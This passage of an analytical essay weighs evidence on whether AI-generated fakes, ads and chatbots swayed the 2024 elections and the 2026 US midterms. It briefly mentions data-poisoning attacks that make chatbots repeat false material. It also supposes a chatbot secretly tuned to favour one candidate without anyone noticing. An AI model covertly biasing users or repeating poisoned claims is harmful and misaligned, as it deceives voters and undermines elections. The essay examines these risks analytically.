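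The argument has two gaps. First, a falsehood that only pleases people who already agree with it could still affect an election by changing who votes. The clearest effect in the 2020 trial was on turnout, among people leaning each way, and a fake that angers a candidate's supporters could send more of them to vote without converting anyone. Second, demand has little to do with false information about voting itself. The Biden robocall reached people who had not been looking for a reason to skip the primary.

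### A recurring panic

Simon and Altay use the researcher Amy Orben's idea of a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics" to explain why so many people expected a disaster. In this cycle, each new technology sets off the same alarm and society learns little from the last one. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of earlier alarms. A 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent, but it died in the Senate. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model partly for fear of misinformation, and in 2023 reporters raised the same fear about Meta's LLaMA.

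Simon and Altay suggest that several groups had reasons to exaggerate. AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, even dangerous. Journalists and policymakers treated computer scientists as authorities on how voters behave, which is outside their field. Bold predictions attract attention and funding. Politicians can look active on AI while avoiding harder problems. But they also list motives they consider reasonable, such as wanting to act before a technology becomes entrenched, or having seen digital tools do damage in a fragile democracy.

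Simon and Altay add that alarm can itself do harm, because voters who hear that AI is corrupting elections may trust the results less. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily put it more strongly at an event reported by Harvard's Ash Center: "AI panic is itself a democracy problem." Simon and Altay expect this effect to be small too.

Past panics are a reason to be suspicious of the next warning, but they can't show that it is wrong. A warning can be true whatever people's motives for giving it, and GPT-2 was far weaker than the tools people feared in 2024. The argument about panics adds little if the argument about persuasion fails.

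### Close races, chatbots and obscure contests

Small average effects can still decide a close election. The 2020 trial gives a rough idea of the scale. Suppose a similar campaign targets 100,000 people, half leaning each way. If people vote the way they lean, the campaign's side gains 200 votes (0.4% of 50,000) and the opponent loses 150 (0.3% of 50,000), moving the margin by 350. The campaign would have had to target about 8.4 million such people to reverse Trump's 29,397-vote win in Wisconsin, more than live in the state. It would have needed to target only about 53,000 to reverse the 187-vote result in California's 13th district.

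The objection is right about a few very close races. The reply is that almost anything, including the weather, could have decided a race won by 187 votes, whereas the warnings had presented AI as exceptional. Simon and Altay argue that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, but concede that it "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence". They also claim that mass manipulation would have shown up in gaps between polls and results, but this works only for large effects, since polls can't detect small ones.

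Averages can also hide voters who are easy to persuade. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, an American labour organisation, ran early experiments to find such voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. AI might make such targeting cheaper. Simon and Altay answer that messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were not measurably more persuasive than generic ones. They also point out that most American campaigns in 2024 used AI for routine work such as emails and event logistics. But campaigns could choose to use AI differently in later elections.

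The evidence from ads is even weaker when applied to chatbots, because a chatbot can answer a voter's doubts. Simon and Altay acknowledge that conversations with chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments, but point out that the experimenters paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation. This was a good reply in 2024, when about 5% of people surveyed in six countries had used generative AI for the latest news. It is weaker now that voters start the conversations themselves. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people use chatbots to find election information. Simon and Altay's remaining point is that, when they wrote, no AI company had offered to let parties shape a chatbot's answers.

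Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their analysis of demand may fit best in polarised, close races where the main parties are equally able to reach voters. In a school board or county judge election, many voters know nothing about the candidates and have no settled view for a falsehood to match, and the falsehood may be the only thing they see about the race. Aggarwal and colleagues say the ads in their trial added less than they would have in a less visible election, because voters in swing states were already seeing many political messages. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more impact where little else circulates, but ask why it would do better there than an ordinary lie. Perhaps it wouldn't, but the main counts for 2024 covered national elections, so there is hardly any evidence either way. This seems the most serious gap in the argument that the alarm was overblown.

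### Prevented, or never likely?

The warnings may have worked by prompting precautions. In 2024, 16 American states passed laws on AI in elections, many of them requiring labels on synthetic media close to a vote. The FCC ruled on AI voices in robocalls within weeks of the fake Biden call. In February, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord in Munich to combat deceptive AI content about elections. OpenAI's image generator refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates. Schiff told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans "all mattered". Latkowski and Schiller's *The First AI Elections* describes a year of meetings at which Aspen Digital, part of an American think tank, prepared election officials and technology companies for fakes.

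Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, credits the AI companies' own measures, relying largely on their reports. Anthropic, for instance, found that fewer than 1% of conversations with its Claude chatbot touched on elections and that only a small proportion of those broke its rules. But these figures would also be low if few people had wanted to misuse Claude. Anthropic also did not use its monitoring tool until the American vote, after most of the year's elections were over.

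Schneier and Sanders disagree, calling OpenAI's enforcement of its ban on political uses ineffective and saying that actual use was widespread. PolitiFact's own test supports them, since Meta's image generator readily produced pictures that fitted the story about Haitians eating pets. Simon and Altay concede that the warnings may have done some good, and that overreacting may do less harm than underreacting in the long run.

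Several comparisons could help to separate harm that safeguards prevented from harm that was never likely:

- **Between places.** Researchers could compare states that passed laws with similar states that did not. This would work best for robocalls and local mailings, because a video on X crosses state lines.
- **Between tools.** If refusals held back a real threat, harmful fakes should come disproportionately from generators with few restrictions. AI companies could also check whether refused users gave up, rephrased the request or left.
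- **Over time.** If a platform drops a safeguard and nothing gets worse at the next election, the safeguard was probably not what kept things calm.

Nobody has done these comparisons for 2024, but figures from India and Bangladesh allow a crude version of the first. AI-generated content made up about 1% of viral WhatsApp messages in the Indian study and 1.9% of fact-checked items in Bangladesh. American state laws and the robocall ruling did not apply in either country, so they can't explain the low figures. The AI companies' own rules might explain them, since people in many countries use the same tools.

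Cheap fakes, such as slowed-down videos, can help test whether safeguards on AI tools mattered, because those safeguards don't apply to them. Their effects are better evidence than their prevalence, since people would have turned to cheap fakes whether AI fakes were of little use or safeguards had blocked them. Cheap fakes were far more common than AI fakes and faced fewer obstacles, yet there is no sign that they caused the disaster people had feared from AI. So if AI had merely supplied more fakes of the same kind, removing the safeguards would probably have made little difference to the results. This reasoning doesn't extend to things a cheap fake can't do, such as telephoning thousands of voters and answering each of them.

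## Harm that results do not show, and the argument that the risk was deferred

The sceptics' argument is mainly about votes, but AI can do harm without changing any. Stockwell described several such harms in the same submission to Parliament that reported no conclusive evidence of an effect on results.

### Harms recorded in 2024

The best documented harm is sexual. During the British campaign, Channel 4 News reported on deepfake pornography of leading women politicians, many of whom described feeling distressed or "sick". Such a clip hurts the woman in it whether or not anyone believes it, so establishing the harm doesn't require data on voters. Stockwell warned that further cases might discourage women from standing for office. Testing this forecast would mean finding women who had considered standing and asking why they didn't.

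*AI-pocalypse Now?*, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler's 2024 analysis for the Munich Security Conference, reports that about 90% of all deepfakes are sexual images of women made without their consent. Its source dates from 2019, before generative AI reached the public, so the share may have changed. If it is still close to 90%, lists of deepfakes meant to sway voters cover a small part of the deepfakes people make.

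Another British case involved a real candidate rather than a deepfake. Mark Matlock, who stood for the right-wing party Reform UK, had a profile picture that looked AI-edited. Rumours spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse and had to tell a newspaper that he was not AI. The facts are solid, since Matlock could give his own account, but this is a single candidate.

The evidence that voters were unsure what was real is much weaker. Stockwell wrote that "some users" expressed confusion about whether election material was authentic, but gave no number or comparison with earlier elections. People who comment on posts are also not typical of voters, and voters may be better off wondering whether a video is genuine than never questioning it.

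The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated. Carr and Köhler give an example from India, where a candidate called an audio clip of himself criticising his own party a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. They also describe a reversed version, in which people dismiss genuine evidence to attack the person it shows rather than to protect themselves. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, people falsely claimed that his Oval Office address and his phone calls to Kamala Harris's campaign were deepfakes, which fed doubts about his health.

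Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he considers this the main harm from AI-made media, worse than people falling for fakes (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). He may be right, but these cases show only that people tried it. Nobody measured how many Indian voters believed the denial, or how many would have believed a denial that didn't involve AI, such as a claim that an enemy had spliced the tape. Politicians denied real recordings long before AI, so the dividend from AI is only the additional people who now accept the denial. That number could even be negative if people respond to fakes by relying more on sources they know. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* suggests that large amounts of AI content may increase demand for authentic content.

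Exaggerated warnings can make the problem worse. Stockwell blamed "overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI for the climate in which the Matlock rumour spread. A politician who wants to deny a real recording needs an audience that already distrusts recordings, and alarming headlines about deepfakes help to create one. Still, nobody has shown that the people who doubted Matlock had read such headlines. The argument also doesn't apply to the pornographic clips of women, because playing down the danger would not have stopped anyone from making them.

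### The case for deferral

Carr and Köhler accepted in October 2024 that AI's effect on elections had so far been negligible, but they did not expect this to last. An EU commissioner had compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", and they wrote that the bomb had not gone off "but the fuse has been lit".

They gave four reasons for the quiet year. Governments and companies had introduced safeguards. Campaigns held back for fear of damaging their reputations. The tools were still imperfect, so people who were already good at making misleading edits had little reason to switch. Most voters had firm preferences, and most disinformation reached a small, already partisan audience.

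The deferral argument depends on which of these reasons mattered most. If safeguards, campaigns' restraint and the quality of the tools limited AI's effect, that limit was temporary, because safeguards can lapse, campaigns can lose their inhibitions and tools improve. But better video generators don't weaken voters' loyalty to a party. If voters' habits were the main reason, as Simon and Altay argue, later elections should look much like 2024, even with more AI use.

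Carr and Köhler also named three trends that they expected to bring more disruption:

- AI would become more persuasive, especially through companion chatbots that people come to trust.
- AI content would become so common in politics that voters could no longer easily tell an approved campaign video from a malicious fake.
- People would tire of sorting through low-quality material and stop following political news at all.

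An obvious objection to the argument that the risk was deferred is that people have made similar forecasts before. In 2019, Texas and California passed laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates shortly before elections, in time for the 2020 presidential race. The most damaging falsehoods about that race, the claims that it was stolen, did not depend on deepfakes. In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would draw more actors into influence operations, make campaigns larger and cheaper, and make messages more credible and harder to detect. In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that expectations of more sophisticated and convincing operations had been "largely overstated".

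These early predictions can't prove the next one wrong, but they show the problem with a forecast that has no date, which is that anyone can repeat it after every quiet election. The 2023 forecast is more useful because it had separate parts, and the part about scale came true while the part about credibility mostly hadn't by 2025. The deferral argument also combines separate predictions: that there will be more AI content, that it will persuade more people, and that it will change results. The first can come true without the second, and the second without the third.

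### More AI content

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) described AI misuse in that year's votes, including financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. The conduct of some political parties made these problems worse, as did data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat to users. These examples suggest that people were finding new uses for the tools, but they don't show how often such misuse occurred.

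Graphika's research gives a better idea of the scale of influence operations. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that uses language models to rewrite and translate news articles, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published text. A network probably based in China, which Graphika named Falsos Amigos, republished Chinese state television articles through 11 websites and 16 social media accounts. Some of the articles still had the broadcaster's logo on the pictures. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a pro-Russian operation posted AI-made cartoons and videos accusing President Maia Sandu and her party of corruption. These posts appeared to gain no traction.

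Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that few real people engaged with these operations, but there are reasons for caution. One set of YouTube channels gathered 120 million views and very few genuine comments. The researchers count that as failure, but if the views were real, people still watched the videos. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, reported that CopyCop had already achieved very high visibility. Operations whose staff forget to delete their prompts are also the easiest to catch, so the known operations may be less skilled than average.

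In the US midterms of November 2026 the increase came mostly from American campaigns, acting openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running list of ads made or enhanced with AI:

| 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads from the Republican side | Ads with no AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 52% |
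| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million | about 80% | over 70% |

The May figures come mainly from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Trade and business coverage of the October update includes Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The comparable estimate for the 2024 elections was $50,000, according to Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026).

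After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported the final figure from Tuquero's reporting for Poynter, a journalism institute. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The increase from an earlier Republican share of 80% probably reflects a different way of counting. New ads alone could have raised the share that much only if the number of ads had doubled in three weeks and every new ad was Republican, yet spending rose by only about a third.

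All of these totals are too low. The Wesleyan Media Project found ads through news reports, AI labels and its own coders' judgement, so it would miss an ad whose script came from a chatbot or whose AI images looked ordinary. The Republican share therefore covers only the AI ads that people noticed. Some of the growth since 2024 may also come from people looking harder, but that can't plausibly explain a jump from $50,000 to $187 million.

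Simon and Altay expected little from AI fakes mainly because the fakes would struggle to get noticed, but advertisers can buy attention. By mid-October, advertisers had spent an average of more than $600,000 on each ad on the list, and almost none of that can have gone toward generating pictures.

The ads were quite different from the secret, last-minute forgeries people had feared in 2024, though. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that voters would not have taken literally, in which Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, appeared as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, fought as a gladiator.

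The ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, are harder to classify. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking him over several days in the spring. In one invented scene, PolitiFact reported, a lifelike Talarico says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Later Republican ads portrayed him as a Bible-defacing radical who supported sex-change surgery for children. Talarico answered with an ad in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks and denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party. Another of his ads carried the words "Made by humans, not AI."

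A viewer could know that the videos were artificial and still believe that Talarico had said such things. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, would probably have done better to present Talarico's quotes on their own. Mixing a candidate's real words with invented scenes makes it hard for voters to tell which part is false. The videos also harmed Talarico regardless of what voters believed, because he used advertising time on denials.

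The forecast of more AI content has come true, and within two years for American campaign advertising. Carr and Köhler were right that campaigns would lose their restraint, although in this election one party lost much more of it than the other.

### More persuasive content

AI ads and AI chatbots need separate treatment here, because the evidence for them points in different directions.

There is little sign that AI-generated ads are especially persuasive. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But people can like an ad without being persuaded by it, and a finding about product ads may not apply to political ones. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that the emotional effect of an ad can last even when voters recognise it as synthetic.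 That may well be true of the Talarico ads, but it would be equally true of ads that use cartoons.

Experiments published in Nature and Science in December 2025 found that conversations with a chatbot could move people towards a candidate more than video or television ads do, and that chatbots tuned for political persuasion may make more misleading claims.

A chatbot could persuade people better than an ad and still change few votes, since ordinary campaign messages barely change how people vote in American general elections. A campaign would also have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, a difficulty Simon and Altay had pointed out.

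Carr and Köhler feared a chatbot that avoids this difficulty by adding disinformation to conversations people are having anyway. It would have to wait for politics to come up, so it would probably persuade each user less than a chatbot that argues openly, but it could reach far more people.

As in the earlier arithmetic for fakes, the margin moves by twice the share of voters reached times the net share of them who switch sides, so reach matters as much as persuasive power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign persuades 1% of voters to talk to its chatbot and a net 5% of them switch. The margin moves by 2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.1 percentage points. Now suppose that the maker of a popular chatbot secretly makes it favor one candidate, that half of all voters use it, and that a net 1% of them switch. The margin moves by 2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 percentage point, which is more than Trump's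 lead in Wisconsin in 2024.

That second calculation probably overstates the chatbot's effect, because many users may never discuss politics with it and few people change their vote for president. A company would also have to bias its product for weeks without anyone noticing. But the calculation shows that a weak effect on a very large audience can outweigh a strong effect on a small one, so the most worrying actor may be an AI company, or someone who has poisoned its data, rather than a campaign with a persuasive chatbot.

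### Changed results

Some of the candidates best known for AI ads lost during the midterm cycle, including Pratt in Los Angeles and Hilton in California, but their losses don't prove that the ads didn't work. After Pratt's defeat, Washington Monthly (2026) argued that AI ads were likely to make voters suspicious because most Americans are concerned about the rise of AI, but it acknowledged that one mayoral campaign was not enough to support sweeping conclusions.

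A defeat is very weak evidence about whether the ads worked. Pratt might have lost by more without them, and an ad that gains two points for a candidate who is ten points behind has worked even though the candidate still loses. Candidates who are behind also have more reason to try a stunt, which would make AI ads look ineffective even if they helped.

Adding more races doesn't solve the problem, because 80% or more of the AI ads came from the Republican side. Comparing candidates who used them with candidates who didn't would largely mean comparing Republicans with Democrats in a midterm under a Republican president, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. If Republicans who used AI ads did badly, the cause could be the ads, the president or food prices. It would have been just as hard to identify the cause if they had done well.

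FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that Pratt's videos were aimed less at Los Angeles voters than at online influencers who already liked him, and that such videos can attract followers and donations nationwide. AI ads could also have lost votes. Talarico's campaign clearly thought it could gain from voters' dislike of AI, and an ad apparently aimed at Pratt ended with the words "No AI was used in the making of this video." An AI ad that drives away more people than it wins over still affects the result, though not in the way anyone warned about.

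The prediction that AI would change results has therefore been neither tested nor refuted for 2026. Nothing suggests a large effect, and the field experiments on ordinary advertising make one unlikely, but no evidence rules out a half-point shift in a close race.

Researchers could now get better evidence by testing cartoonish ads that campaigns already intend to broadcast, which would avoid the ethical objection to testing a fake scandal on real voters. A sponsor could make two versions of the same message, one with AI and one without, and randomly choose which towns see each, much as Coppock and colleagues did with Florida ZIP codes. Local races would be the best place to start because, as Stockwell warned in 2025, their voters may be easier to sway and fewer fact-checkers are watching.
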